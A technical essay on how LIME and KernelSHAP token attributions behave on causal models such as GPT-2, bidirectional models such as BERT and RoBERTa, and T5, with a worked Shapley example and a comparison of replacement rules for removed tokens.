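# LIME and KernelSHAP on causal and bidirectional language models

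## Token attribution and the three kinds of transformer language model

Token attribution explains a single output of a language model by giving each input token (a word or a piece of a word) a score for how much it contributed to that output. Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and it labels "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" positive with a probability of 0.93. An attribution might give "superb" a large positive score, "thin" a negative score and "the" a score close to zero. If "plot" got most of the credit instead, a user would have reason to distrust either the model or the attribution, and it is often hard to tell which is at fault.

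LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and KernelSHAP, a member of the SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) family, are two well-known methods for producing such scores. Both alter the input many times, record the model's output for each altered copy and fit one score per token to the results. Researchers call them model-agnostic because neither method uses the model's weights or intermediate calculations, so the same code runs on any text classifier.

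One claim is that methods that see only inputs and outputs can work on one kind of language model and fail on another. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) reports results that seem to support it. The researchers trained BERT and GPT-2, two language models of different design, to classify film reviews, then deleted tokens according to each method's scores, in a test where lower values are better. LIME scored 0.024 on BERT and 0.230 on GPT-2, almost ten times worse. SHAP's score rose only from 0.026 to 0.042, which was the best result of any method on GPT-2. Since LIME appears to fail and SHAP appears to succeed on the same model, GPT-2's design cannot be the whole explanation.

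In *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider attribution particularly well suited to models like BERT, because BERT's training task gives it stable, context-rich representations of each token. They also list attribution methods for GPT-2, Llama 2 and T5, which have other designs.

LIME has no access to a model's construction, but its scores still depend on it, because they are computed from the model's outputs on altered texts and the construction determines those outputs. For example, deleting "superb" from the review leaves "The plot is thin but the acting is", a fragment that few people would write. The probability the model then returns depends on whether its training included anything like such a fragment, on which other tokens had taken up information from "superb", and on the position from which the answer is read.

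### Self-attention and the causal mask

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the design on which BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 all build. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (twelve in the smaller version of BERT). In every layer, a step called self-attention computes for each token $i$ a weighted average over the sequence:

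$$s_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m=1}^{n}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens. The layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from each token's current vector, and $d_k$ is the length of the queries and keys. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of token $j$'s value in the average for token $i$, and it grows with the match between the query of $i$ and the key of $j$. For each token $i$, the weights are positive and sum to one. The layer adds the weighted average of the values to the token's old vector and passes the sum through a small network that treats each position separately. Real models compute several such averages in parallel and combine them. Since every other step acts on each position separately, one token can affect another's vector only through attention.

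In a bidirectional model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, every token can attend to every other. In a causal model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Vaswani and colleagues imposed this restriction with a causal mask, which sets the match scores for all later tokens to minus infinity before the exponential, so that $\alpha_{ij}=0$ whenever $j>i$. With three tokens and equal match scores, a bidirectional layer gives each token a third of the weight at every position. Under the causal mask, the first token gets all the weight at the first position, the first two tokens get half each at the second, and all three get a third each at the third.

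The restriction holds however many layers the model has. At each layer, the fourth token's vector is computed only from the vectors of the first four tokens, so its final vector depends only on those four tokens. In the review, a causal model computes the same vector for "thin" whether the acting is superb or dreadful, while in BERT the vector for "thin" can change with the ending. In a causal model, only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text.

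The third kind, the encoder-decoder model, uses both patterns. In T5, the encoder processes the input bidirectionally. The decoder then generates the output one token at a time, with causal attention over the tokens generated so far and full attention over the encoded input.

### What each family learned to predict

Developers train these models in two stages: pretraining on large amounts of unlabelled text, then often fine-tuning on labelled examples of a particular task. The pretraining task has to suit the attention pattern. A model that predicts each next word must not have access to that word, so the causal mask hides it. Without the mask, a word could indirectly "see itself" (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*), and the task would become trivial. A bidirectional model has no causal mask, so some of the words in its pretraining input must be hidden instead.

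OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2, which was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Every token is a prediction target, the input text is uncorrupted, and GPT-2 has no symbol for a missing word.

BERT is trained mainly to predict hidden words. The training procedure selects 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of those with a special [MASK] token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. "My dog is hairy" might become "my dog is [MASK]" or "my dog is apple". About 12% of the tokens in the pretraining input are therefore mask tokens, while the fine-tuning input contains none. Devlin and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and use the random and unchanged tokens to reduce it. BERT is also trained to predict whether the second of two passages follows the first in the original document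 or comes from a different one.

RoBERTa keeps BERT's bidirectional design and masked-word task. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) drew a new set of masks each time a sequence came up, whereas the original BERT training showed each sequence with the same mask four times. They also dropped the next-passage task and trained for longer on about ten times as much text. They replaced BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces with one of 50,000 units built from bytes, using GPT-2's encoding. The new vocabulary matters for attribution because tokens receive the scores, and the same review can split into different tokens in BERT and in RoBERTa.

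T5's pretraining task, called span corruption, lies between filling gaps and writing text. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) also remove 15% of the tokens, but they replace each unbroken run with a single marker, called a sentinel. From "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" they remove "for inviting" and "last". The encoder receives the sentence with a different sentinel in each gap, and the decoder writes out the missing words, using the sentinels to mark which gap they belong to. T5 therefore has a symbol for missing text, but it stands for a span of unknown length rather than a single token. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that a version of T5 pretrained only on this task, such as T5.1.1, has never processed an input without sentinels. For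 such a model, before any fine-tuning, the intact review is the unfamiliar input. This affects what should replace the tokens removed from a text, and much of the argument depends on that choice.

Comparing BERT with GPT-2 means comparing attention pattern and pretraining task together, usually along with other differences. Devlin and colleagues built the smaller BERT to match the first GPT, and call the two "nearly identical" in architecture apart from the masking. Yet BERT's training added 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia to the 800 million words of books that GPT had, and used batches four times as large.

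Raffel and colleagues separated these factors by training two single-stack models of equal size and compute on the same gap-filling objective. One used a causal mask throughout, while the other used it only for the output and could attend freely within the input. On GLUE, a collection of English classification tasks, the causal model averaged 74.70 and the other 81.82. Switching the second model's objective to plain language modelling lowered its average only to 79.68, so in these runs the mask made more difference than the pretraining task. These scores measure accuracy, and an accurate model is not necessarily easy to explain. A clean test of the claim about attribution would still need two models that differ only in the mask, whereas BERT and GPT-2 differ in other ways too.

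### Where the class is read out

The classifier makes its prediction from the final-layer vector of one token, called the readout token. The attention pattern determines that token's position.

BERT puts a special token, [CLS], in front of every text. Fine-tuning adds one layer of weights that turns the final [CLS] vector $h$ into class probabilities, $\mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$. For two classes and the smaller BERT's vectors of 768 numbers, $W$ has only 1,536 weights. [CLS] can sit at the front because it attends to the whole text. In a causal model, a token at the front attends only to itself, so its vector would be the same for every text and useless for classification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Behrendt and colleagues which found that other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful context that the [CLS] vector discards. An attribution for BERT's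 classification can reflect only the information that reaches the final [CLS] vector, which may be less than the model encoded about the text.

When GPT-2 is used as a classifier, the added layer takes its input from the last token, the only one with access to the whole text. Software that processes texts in batches pads the shorter ones, so the layer must use the last real token rather than a padding token.

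T5 outputs the name of the class as a word, without an added layer, so the natural quantity to explain is the probability of that word. The model can also output something other than a class name. Raffel and colleagues counted any such output as wrong (their example is "hamburger") but never saw one from their trained models.

| Model family | Attention over the input | Pretraining task | Mask token | Class readout |
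|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Bidirectional | Masked words; next passage | Yes, one per hidden token | [CLS], the first token |
| RoBERTa | Bidirectional | Masked words | Yes, one per hidden token | First token, as in BERT |
| T5 | Bidirectional in the encoder | Span corruption | Sentinels, one per hidden span | Generated label word |
| GPT-2 | Causal | Next token | None | Last real token, when fine-tuned as a classifier |

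The last row is qualified because a causal model can also classify without an added layer. A user can give it a prompt such as "Review: The plot is thin but the acting is superb. Sentiment:" and read its prediction for the next token. The model assigns a probability to each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, so "positive" shares the probability with "good", "mixed" and a line break. The prompt's wording is also part of the input, so an attribution method must either score "Sentiment:" along with the review or hold it fixed. A fine-tuned classifier returns only one number per class, and its weights have been adjusted using labelled reviews.

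Results for a causal model used as a classifier cannot be assumed to hold for one used to generate text, or vice versa. The GPT-2 figures from Leemann and colleagues are for a fine-tuned classifier, whereas most people use causal models to generate text. A model's size does not indicate which use is involved, since the same researchers also added a classification layer to BLOOM, a causal model with 7.1 billion parameters.

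### Faithfulness, fidelity and stability

An attribution method can "fail" on GPT-2 in several senses, depending on which property its scores lack. One such property is faithfulness, or how well an attribution reflects what the model actually used. Palikhe and colleagues centre their survey on the contrast between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an attribution is to readers. Scores that rank "superb" highest will convince most readers, even if the model relied on "but". Nobody can observe directly what a model used, so tests of faithfulness rely on proxies such as the deletion test.

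Fidelity is easier to measure. LIME fits an additive surrogate, a simple model that predicts the output as a constant plus a fixed score for each token present. Fidelity is how accurately the surrogate predicts the real model's output on altered inputs. A probability of 0.93 corresponds to log odds (the logarithm of the probability of "positive" divided by that of "negative") of about 2.6. If "superb" has a score of 3.0, the surrogate predicts log odds of −0.4 without it, or a probability of 0.40. Fidelity at that point is high if the real model returns 0.41 and low if it returns 0.75.

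A surrogate can have one of these two properties without the other, and *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) lists the gap between them among the neglected topics in this literature. A surrogate may predict a model's outputs on garbled fragments very accurately and still misdescribe how the model handles the intact sentence. Conversely, a surrogate with low fidelity can still rank the tokens usefully, even if its scores get the amounts wrong. Leemann and colleagues argue that no additive surrogate can have high fidelity to a transformer, including BERT, yet in their deletion test LIME scores 0.024 on BERT, close to the best result of 0.023.

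Stability is how little an attribution changes after a small edit to the input, such as replacing "acting" with "performance". It is convenient to measure because it requires no knowledge of what the model used, but for the same reason it cannot replace a measure of faithfulness. A method that gave every token the same score would be perfectly stable but uninformative. If a small edit changes which words the model relies on, a faithful attribution must change too.

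## How LIME and KernelSHAP turn altered inputs into token scores

LIME and KernelSHAP both compute an attribution in six steps. The software splits the text into features, which may be words or tokens. It draws many coalitions (sets of features to leave in place) and applies a replacement rule, such as deletion, to everything outside each coalition. It then queries the model on every altered copy and weights each copy. Finally, it fits an additive surrogate to the weighted results, and the surrogate's scores are the attribution.

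Let $v(S)$ be the model's output on the copy in which only the coalition $S$ remains. The surrogate's prediction for that copy is

$$g(S)=\phi_0+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$ and $\phi_0$ is a constant. LIME and KernelSHAP can use the same features, the same replacement rule and the same model, and therefore get the same values of $v(S)$. They can still produce different scores, because they weight the copies differently.

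### LIME and its defaults for text

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME as a way to approximate a complicated model near one particular input. LIME looks for the surrogate that minimises

$$\sum_{S}\pi(S)\,\bigl(v(S)-g(S)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi(S)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(S)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The distance $D(S)$ measures how far the altered copy is from the original, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance. If $m$ of $n$ words remain, that distance is $1-\sqrt{m/n}$, which is 0 for the intact text, 0.29 when half the words are removed and 1 when none are left. The term $\Omega(g)$ keeps the explanation short by ruling out any surrogate with more than $K$ non-zero scores. Finding the best surrogate exactly is intractable, so they first pick $K$ words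 with the lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refit those words by least squares. They draw each coalition by choosing its size uniformly at random and then picking its members at random.

The LIME library differs from the paper in some details. By default, its text explainer draws 5,000 copies, uses a kernel width of 25, reports at most ten words and fits the scores by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The code multiplies the distance $D$, which never exceeds 1, by 100 before applying the kernel, then takes the square root of the exponential. The resulting weight is $\exp(-8D^2)$, so a copy with half its words counts about half as much as the original.

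LIME's default features are words, split at spaces and punctuation, rather than the model's own tokens. By default, LIME deletes every occurrence of a word at once. Removing "is" from the film review leaves "The plot thin but the acting superb", and the two occurrences share one score. According to the documentation, the alternative setting is for classifiers that use word order, as BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 do. That setting scores each position separately, but it also replaces the removed word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting it.

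Other libraries implement LIME differently. In ferret, a library for explaining transformers, LIME masks tokens by default and draws at most 5,000 samples. Interpreto draws only 100 samples, alters each word with probability 0.5, and explains the model's raw class scores (logits) instead of its probabilities. According to the documentation of ELI5, which has its own implementation, a different neighbourhood size can produce the opposite explanation. LIME results for an architecture are hard to interpret without these settings.

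### KernelSHAP and the Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the tokens are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Add the tokens one at a time in some order, and record how much the output changes when token $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that change over all orders:

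$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue for Shapley values from three properties in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Local accuracy means that the constant and the scores add up to the model's output on the full input. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets a score of zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition, the feature's score does not fall. Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties. LIME's heuristic weights violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

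The theorem takes $v$ as given, so it determines the scores only after someone has chosen a replacement rule. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the features in $S$. For a text, that means averaging the output over plausible ways to fill in the missing words. They also allow approximations that need less computation, which treat the features as independent or put an average value in each gap. Words have no average value, so text explainers generally use a fixed substitute. Their scores are exact or approximate Shapley values of the model's behaviour under that substitute.

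Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods with human judgement. In one test, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had either fever or cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1. Explanations from 30 participants agreed with SHAP much more closely than with the alternatives. This is evidence that SHAP divides credit as people do in a simple model they understand, which bears more on its plausibility than on its faithfulness when applied to a transformer.

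Computing the formula directly requires the output for all $2^n$ coalitions. KernelSHAP instead obtains the values from a regression with LIME's form, without the penalty $\Omega$ and with the weight

$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions. This forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both, so $\phi_0$ equals $v(\varnothing)$, and $\phi_0$ plus all the scores equals $v(N)$. The regression gives the exact Shapley values if it includes every coalition, and an estimate of them if it includes only a sample.

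### A worked example

The example below uses the three-word review "not very good". The second column contains invented log odds from a sentiment classifier. They follow a familiar pattern in which "very" strengthens "good" and "not" reverses it. The other two columns contain the predictions of the two fitted surrogates.

| Words left in place | Model | KernelSHAP surrogate | LIME surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
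| none | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| not | −0.5 | −2.08 | −1.39 |
| very | 0 | −0.08 | 1.40 |
| good | 2 | 0.67 | 1.49 |
| not, very | −0.5 | −2.17 | −0.66 |
| not, good | −1 | −1.42 | −0.56 |
| very, good | 2.5 | 0.58 | 2.22 |
| not, very, good | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.17 |

With three words there are six orders. "Not" comes first in two of them, last in two, directly after "very" alone in one and directly after "good" alone in one. Its Shapley value is therefore

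$$\phi_{\text{not}}=\tfrac13(-0.5)+\tfrac16(-0.5)+\tfrac16(-3)+\tfrac13(-4)=-2.083$$

The −3 is the drop from 2 to −1 when "not" joins "good", and the −4 is the drop from 2.5 to −1.5 when it joins "very good". The other two values follow in the same way:

$$\phi_{\text{very}}=\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac16(0)+\tfrac16(0.5)+\tfrac13(-0.5)=-0.083$$

$$\phi_{\text{good}}=\tfrac13(2)+\tfrac16(-0.5)+\tfrac16(2.5)+\tfrac13(-1)=0.667$$

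They sum to −1.5, the output for the whole phrase.

The regression gives the same answer. For $n=3$, KernelSHAP gives all six coalitions of one or two words the same weight, 1/3. The scores must sum to −1.5, so subtracting a two-word coalition's log odds from −1.5 gives an estimate of the missing word's score. For example, "very good" has log odds of 2.5, which gives an estimate of −4 for "not", while "not" alone gives −0.5. The average of the two is −2.25. The same averages for "very" and "good" are −0.25 and 0.5. The three averages sum to −2, which is 0.5 too low, so the constraint adds a third of 0.5 to each, giving scores of −2.083, −0.083 and 0.667.

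These values are exact, but the surrogate built from them has poor fidelity between the two ends. It predicts 0.58 for "very good", while the model returns 2.5. The near-zero score for "very" also hides two opposite effects, since the word raises the output by 0.5 beside "good" and lowers it by 0.5 when "not" is also present.

LIME's default weights give a different result. For comparison, the fit in the table uses log odds instead of the library's usual probabilities, and it leaves out the empty and full inputs, which have almost no influence here. A two-word copy has a weight of 0.76 and a one-word copy 0.24. The scores are −2.05 for "not", 0.73 for "very" and 0.83 for "good", with a constant of 0.67. "Not" has the largest effect in both methods, but "very" has a clear positive score in LIME and almost none in KernelSHAP. The two two-word copies that contain "very" have average log odds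 of 1.0, while the only one without it, "not good", has log odds of −1.

LIME's surrogate also predicts log odds of 0.17 for the full phrase, so it would label a negative review positive. The library includes the original text only once among the 5,000 copies, and LIME doesn't require the surrogate to match the model's output on it. The short phrase exaggerates the problem, because removing one word cuts a third of the text. In a longer review, many copies would be much closer to the original.

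### When "SHAP" is a different algorithm

A score labelled "SHAP" may not come from KernelSHAP. The SHAP library's main interface accepts eight algorithm settings, including "permutation", "partition" and "exact", but not "kernel". The default, "auto", selects an algorithm to suit the model and the masker, the component that applies the replacement rule. For a standard text pipeline, it selects Partition. A programmer's debugging notes, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, trace a call on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, to that algorithm. The ferret library also uses Partition by default and labels the result "Partition SHAP".

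Partition arranges neighbouring tokens in a tree of spans and divides credit between the branches, then within each branch. This produces Owen values, which are Shapley values averaged only over orders that keep each span together. If the tree groups "very good", the order "very, not, good" is excluded, and the scores for the worked example become −2.25, 0 and 0.75. If it groups "not very" instead, they become −2, 0 and 0.5. Both sets sum to −1.5, so a reader cannot tell from local accuracy which tree or algorithm produced a set of scores.

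Restricting the orders saves many queries on a long text, and a grouping that follows the grammar may suit language well. But a study that uses these defaults to compare "LIME and SHAP" is comparing LIME with Partition, so it does not directly test KernelSHAP.

### Which coalitions count most

The two weighting schemes diverge further as the text gets longer. The table below gives the combined weight of all coalitions of each size for a text of 20 distinct words. The two columns have different scales, so only the pattern within each column is meaningful.

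| Words kept, out of 20 | LIME, default width | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

LIME gives a copy less weight as more words are removed, so the fit depends mainly on copies that still resemble the original. KernelSHAP's weighting is symmetrical, so a copy with one word left counts as much as a copy with one word missing. For a 20-word input, copies of these two sizes together hold about 30% of the total weight, and any one-word copy has nearly 50,000 times the weight of any ten-word copy. Very short and nearly complete copies are informative because they come close to isolating one token's effect, either on its own or with all the others present.

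Much of KernelSHAP's evidence therefore comes from inputs with almost no words left. If a model behaves strangely on a single word surrounded by gaps, KernelSHAP is more exposed to that behaviour than LIME. Fragmentary inputs alone therefore can't easily explain why LIME did much worse than SHAP on GPT-2 in the experiment by Leemann and colleagues. Such an explanation would have to show why these inputs affected LIME more, and would also depend on which SHAP algorithm and settings produced the scores.

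### Sampling error and the length of the text

With three words, a computer can query all eight coalitions, so there is no sampling error. Twenty words have about a million coalitions and 100 words about $10^{30}$, so the scores must be estimated from a tiny sample. A fine-tuned classifier normally returns the same output for the same input, so if two runs of LIME on one review disagree, it is because they drew different coalitions.

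The effect of text length is easiest to calculate for Shapley sampling, an older method that estimates each token's score separately from randomly chosen marginal effects. Each effect requires two queries, so 5,000 queries provide 125 effects per token for a 20-token text but only five for a 500-token text. If the effects have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of each score rises from 0.09 to 0.45. The typical score probably also shrinks, because the total is divided among more tokens.

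Regression uses queries more efficiently because every altered copy helps estimate the scores of all tokens. Lundberg and Lee tested this on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 inputs and one that used only 3 of 100, with 200 repeated estimates at each sample size. KernelSHAP needed fewer queries than Shapley sampling for the same accuracy, while LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values. But these are small models of tabular data. A regression also needs more queries than it has unknown scores, so with 100 copies of a 200-word review, unpenalised least squares has no unique solution and the scores depend on whatever penalty the software adds.

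Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because the kernel gives distant samples little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and treats sampling around an input as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) derives closed-form expressions for LIME's coefficients when the number of samples is large. More samples bring the scores closer to that limit, but the limit depends on the kernel and on the model's outputs for altered texts, so an explanation can be perfectly repeatable and still be poor.

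Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, ask how many queries any method would need, however clever its fitting procedure. They treat the explanation as a message and each query as one use of a noisy channel that can carry at most $C$ bits of information about it. If only $k$ of $d$ features matter, identifying which ones takes $\log_2\binom{d}{k}$ bits, and the number of queries $T$ must satisfy roughly

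$$T>\frac{k}{C}\log_2\frac{d}{k}$$

If every feature's score must be known to a given precision, the minimum number of queries grows in proportion to $d$ instead. Picking the 5 words that matter out of 20 takes about 14 bits, and picking 5 out of 200 takes about 31. For the same $C$, a text ten times as long therefore needs a little over twice as many queries to find the 5 words that matter, but ten times as many to score every word. When the required information per query exceeds the channel's capacity, the probability of error approaches one for any method.

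Their simulations suggest that ordinary regression needs many more queries than this limit. With 12 features, 2 of them relevant, an exhaustive search over all pairs began to succeed close to the theoretical minimum. The lasso, which stands in for LIME, needed more queries, and ordinary least squares, which stands in for KernelSHAP, needed the most. The comparison is loose, because both regressions received the same randomly drawn coalitions and least squares did not use KernelSHAP's weights. In an image test with 300 queries, accuracy fell quickly once the image had more than about 150 regions and approached zero at around 300.

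A further simulation, closer to the case of a deterministic classifier, had no random noise but included interactions between pairs of features. When the interactions were strong enough, both regressions made errors that persisted even with a stronger signal. The surrogate cannot represent interactions, so they act like noise in the fit. A model with stronger interactions between words would therefore give less reliable scores from the same number of queries.

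Karakaya and Ercetin suggest that splitting a text into more tokens could make its explanation unrecoverable in the same way, but they do not test this. They also do not measure $C$ for any language model, so their bounds show how the number of queries needed grows, but not whether 5,000 is enough. If they are right, a fixed number of queries will not work equally well for every model, since BERT and GPT-2 can split the same review into different numbers of tokens.

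Causal models have one computational advantage. A causal classifier can make a prediction at every position, using only the tokens up to that point. *Progressive Inference* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) treats these intermediate predictions as approximate outputs for copies of the input with the later tokens masked, so one pass through the model yields up to $n$ queries.

Their simplest method scores each token by the change in the prediction when that token is added. It uses only one of the six orders in the worked example, so it gives −0.5 for "not", 0 for "very" and −1 for "good". A second method masks tokens at random before each pass, sampling the masks so that the resulting coalitions follow KernelSHAP's weighting. The saving depends on an approximation whose error varies with the model, the position and the length of the text. The same shortcut does not work for BERT because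 its attention is bidirectional.

### Where the architecture can enter

The formulas above are the same for every model, so an architecture can change the scores only through the values of $v(S)$ or the choices a user makes to suit the model, such as the replacement rule. Only some models have a mask token, so the same coalition may produce an input similar to the training data for one model and an out-of-distribution input for another.

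Causal and bidirectional models also differ in how a token can affect the output, because the causal mask limits which vectors can change when a token is removed. In GPT-2, deleting the last token also means that the output is read from a different token's vector. The additive fit is a third source of difference, since tokens may interact more strongly in some models than in others, which affects how much of $v(S)$ a sum of separate scores can capture.

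$v$ can stand for different outputs, such as a class score or the probability of a generated word. The scale matters even for a single classifier. In the worked example, adding "very" to "good" raises the log odds from 2.0 to 2.5, but raises the probability only from 0.88 to 0.92.

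## What replaces a removed token, and whether the model was trained on it

The value $v(S)$ is the model's output on a text with some tokens missing. A transformer can't take a gap as input, so the software must fill each gap, close it up or block attention to it. Each option gives the model a different input. The table applies the common replacement rules to "not very good" with "not" removed.

| Replacement rule | Input | Models whose pretraining included such inputs |
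|---|---|---|
| Deletion | very good | All four, as natural fragments |
| Mask token | [MASK] very good | BERT and RoBERTa; T5 with sentinels |
| Padding token | (padding) very good | None, because padding is normally hidden |
| Unknown token | (unknown) very good | BERT and T5, rarely |
| The string "..." | ... very good | All four, as punctuation |
| Hidden attention | not very good, with "not" blocked | None, except for padding |
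| Random words | table very good | BERT and RoBERTa, for 1.5% of tokens |
| Proposed words | really very good | All four, as ordinary text |

### What each model receives

Deletion, LIME's default, works well in this example because "very good" is a natural phrase. But removing five of the nine words in "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" can leave "The is but acting", which is unlike almost anything in the four models' training text. Deletion also moves the remaining tokens to new positions and leaves no sign that anything is missing.

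In BERT and RoBERTa, a mask token marks the gap left by a removed token. To match T5's pretraining, the software would have to replace each run of neighbouring removed tokens with a single sentinel token, using a different sentinel for each run. GPT-2 has no mask or sentinel token. If a user types "[MASK]" into its input, the tokenizer splits the string into ordinary tokens, and if the user adds a new token to the vocabulary, its vector is untrained.

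When a tokenizer defines no mask token, the SHAP library's text masker uses the string "..." instead. GPT-2 therefore receives inputs such as "... very good". T5 does too, because its standard tokenizer lists its sentinels as extra tokens, not as a mask token. Three dots are common on the web, so both models will have seen the string in training, but it also carries meaning. In "The acting is ...", for example, it can suggest that the reviewer is lost for words. The masker can also merge neighbouring gaps into one "...", which shortens the text. Running the same SHAP code on BERT and GPT-2 with default settings therefore compares two replacement rules as well as two models.

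A model learns almost nothing in training about attending to a padding token in the middle of a sentence, because the software normally blocks attention to padding. BERT and T5 use an unknown token for characters outside their vocabularies. RoBERTa and GPT-2 hardly need one, since their byte-based vocabularies can encode any string. GPT-2's only special token marks the end of a document, and users often use it for padding too. If it replaces a removed word and the model can attend to it, it separates the words on either side as if they came from different documents. All these models' tokenizers split LIME's placeholder "UNKWORDZ" into several pieces instead of treating it as an unknown token, so several meaningless tokens replace each removed word.

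Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) introduced hidden attention as a replacement rule in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. The removed token stays in the sequence, but the other tokens cannot attend to it. They set the attention weights for hidden tokens to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one, as described in the paper's supplement. If a token attends to three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, hiding the first changes the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4.

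Unlike deletion, hidden attention leaves the remaining tokens at their original positions. All four models can run with it, but none was trained on text with a blocked token in the middle.

Random words keep the input free of special symbols, but they can add false information, such as a "hardly" that reverses the meaning of a phrase. Words proposed by a language model are more plausible, and they come closest to Lundberg and Lee's definition of $v(S)$ as an average over ways to fill the gap. But after "The plot is thin but the acting is", a language model may well propose "great" or "superb", which barely changes the classifier's output. "Superb" then gets a score near zero even if the classifier relied on it, because the score measures only what the word adds to what its context already implies.

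### How one bad replacement changes every score

The worked example assumed the classifier handles every partial copy sensibly. Suppose instead that an odd replacement for "not" lowers the log odds for "very good" from 2.5 to 1.0, while the other outputs stay the same.

| Word | KernelSHAP before | KernelSHAP after | LIME before | LIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −2.083 | −1.583 | −2.05 | −1.79 |
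| very | −0.083 | −0.333 | 0.73 | −0.15 |
| good | 0.667 | 0.417 | 0.83 | −0.05 |

Only one output changed, but every score did. In general, an error of $\varepsilon$ in the output for a coalition $S$, other than the empty or full one, changes the Shapley values by

$$\Delta\phi_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\varepsilon & \text{if } i\in S\\[2ex]-\dfrac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\varepsilon & \text{if } i\notin S\end{cases}$$

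Here $\varepsilon=-1.5$, so the scores for "very" and "good" each fall by 1.5/6 = 0.25 and the score for "not" rises by 1.5/3 = 0.5. These changes cancel, so the scores still sum to −1.5 and checking local accuracy would not reveal the fault. Checking fidelity would not reveal it either, because the KernelSHAP surrogate fits the faulty outputs better than the sensible ones. Its squared errors over the six partial copies sum to 10.9 before the change and 6.7 after it.

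LIME's scores for "very" and "good" change much more than KernelSHAP's, and its score for "good" turns slightly negative, because the faulty copy is close to the original. In a long text, an artefact confined to nearly empty copies would distort KernelSHAP's scores more than LIME's. A replacement problem could therefore damage LIME more than KernelSHAP on the same model, as in Leemann and colleagues' GPT-2 results, but only if it affected nearly complete copies. Checking this would require the model's outputs for the individual copies.

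Some artefacts don't change how words rank. If the error depends only on how many tokens are missing, it shifts every Shapley value by the same amount. For example, if each mask token lowers the log odds by 0.2, every word's score rises by 0.2, including that of "the". The ranking changes only when the error depends on which words are missing.

### Does masked pretraining help?

Palikhe and colleagues use masked pretraining to justify attribution on BERT-like models, but they do not test this argument. Applied to altered inputs, it implies that a masked review should resemble what BERT and RoBERTa were trained on, since they processed mask tokens throughout pretraining, whereas GPT-2 had no comparable training.

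One weakness of masking is that LIME and KernelSHAP often mask more of a text than the model's training did. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, note that masked language models usually train with 12% or 15% of tokens masked, while tests of explanations mask anything from 0% to 100%. LIME and KernelSHAP cover the same range. For a text of 20 distinct words, copies with at most three words (15%) masked get about 31% of the total weight in LIME and 28% in KernelSHAP. Copies with more than half the words masked get 16% and 49%. Most of the weight in both methods therefore goes to copies with more masks than BERT's pretraining typically included.

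Fine-tuning is the other weakness because the labelled examples usually contain no masks. The model can lose what it learned about the mask token, and the new classification layer was never trained to classify masked text. Madsen and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa by masking every token, which leaves only the length of the text as information. A classifier should still do at least as well as one that always chooses the most frequent class, but RoBERTa did worse after ordinary fine-tuning.

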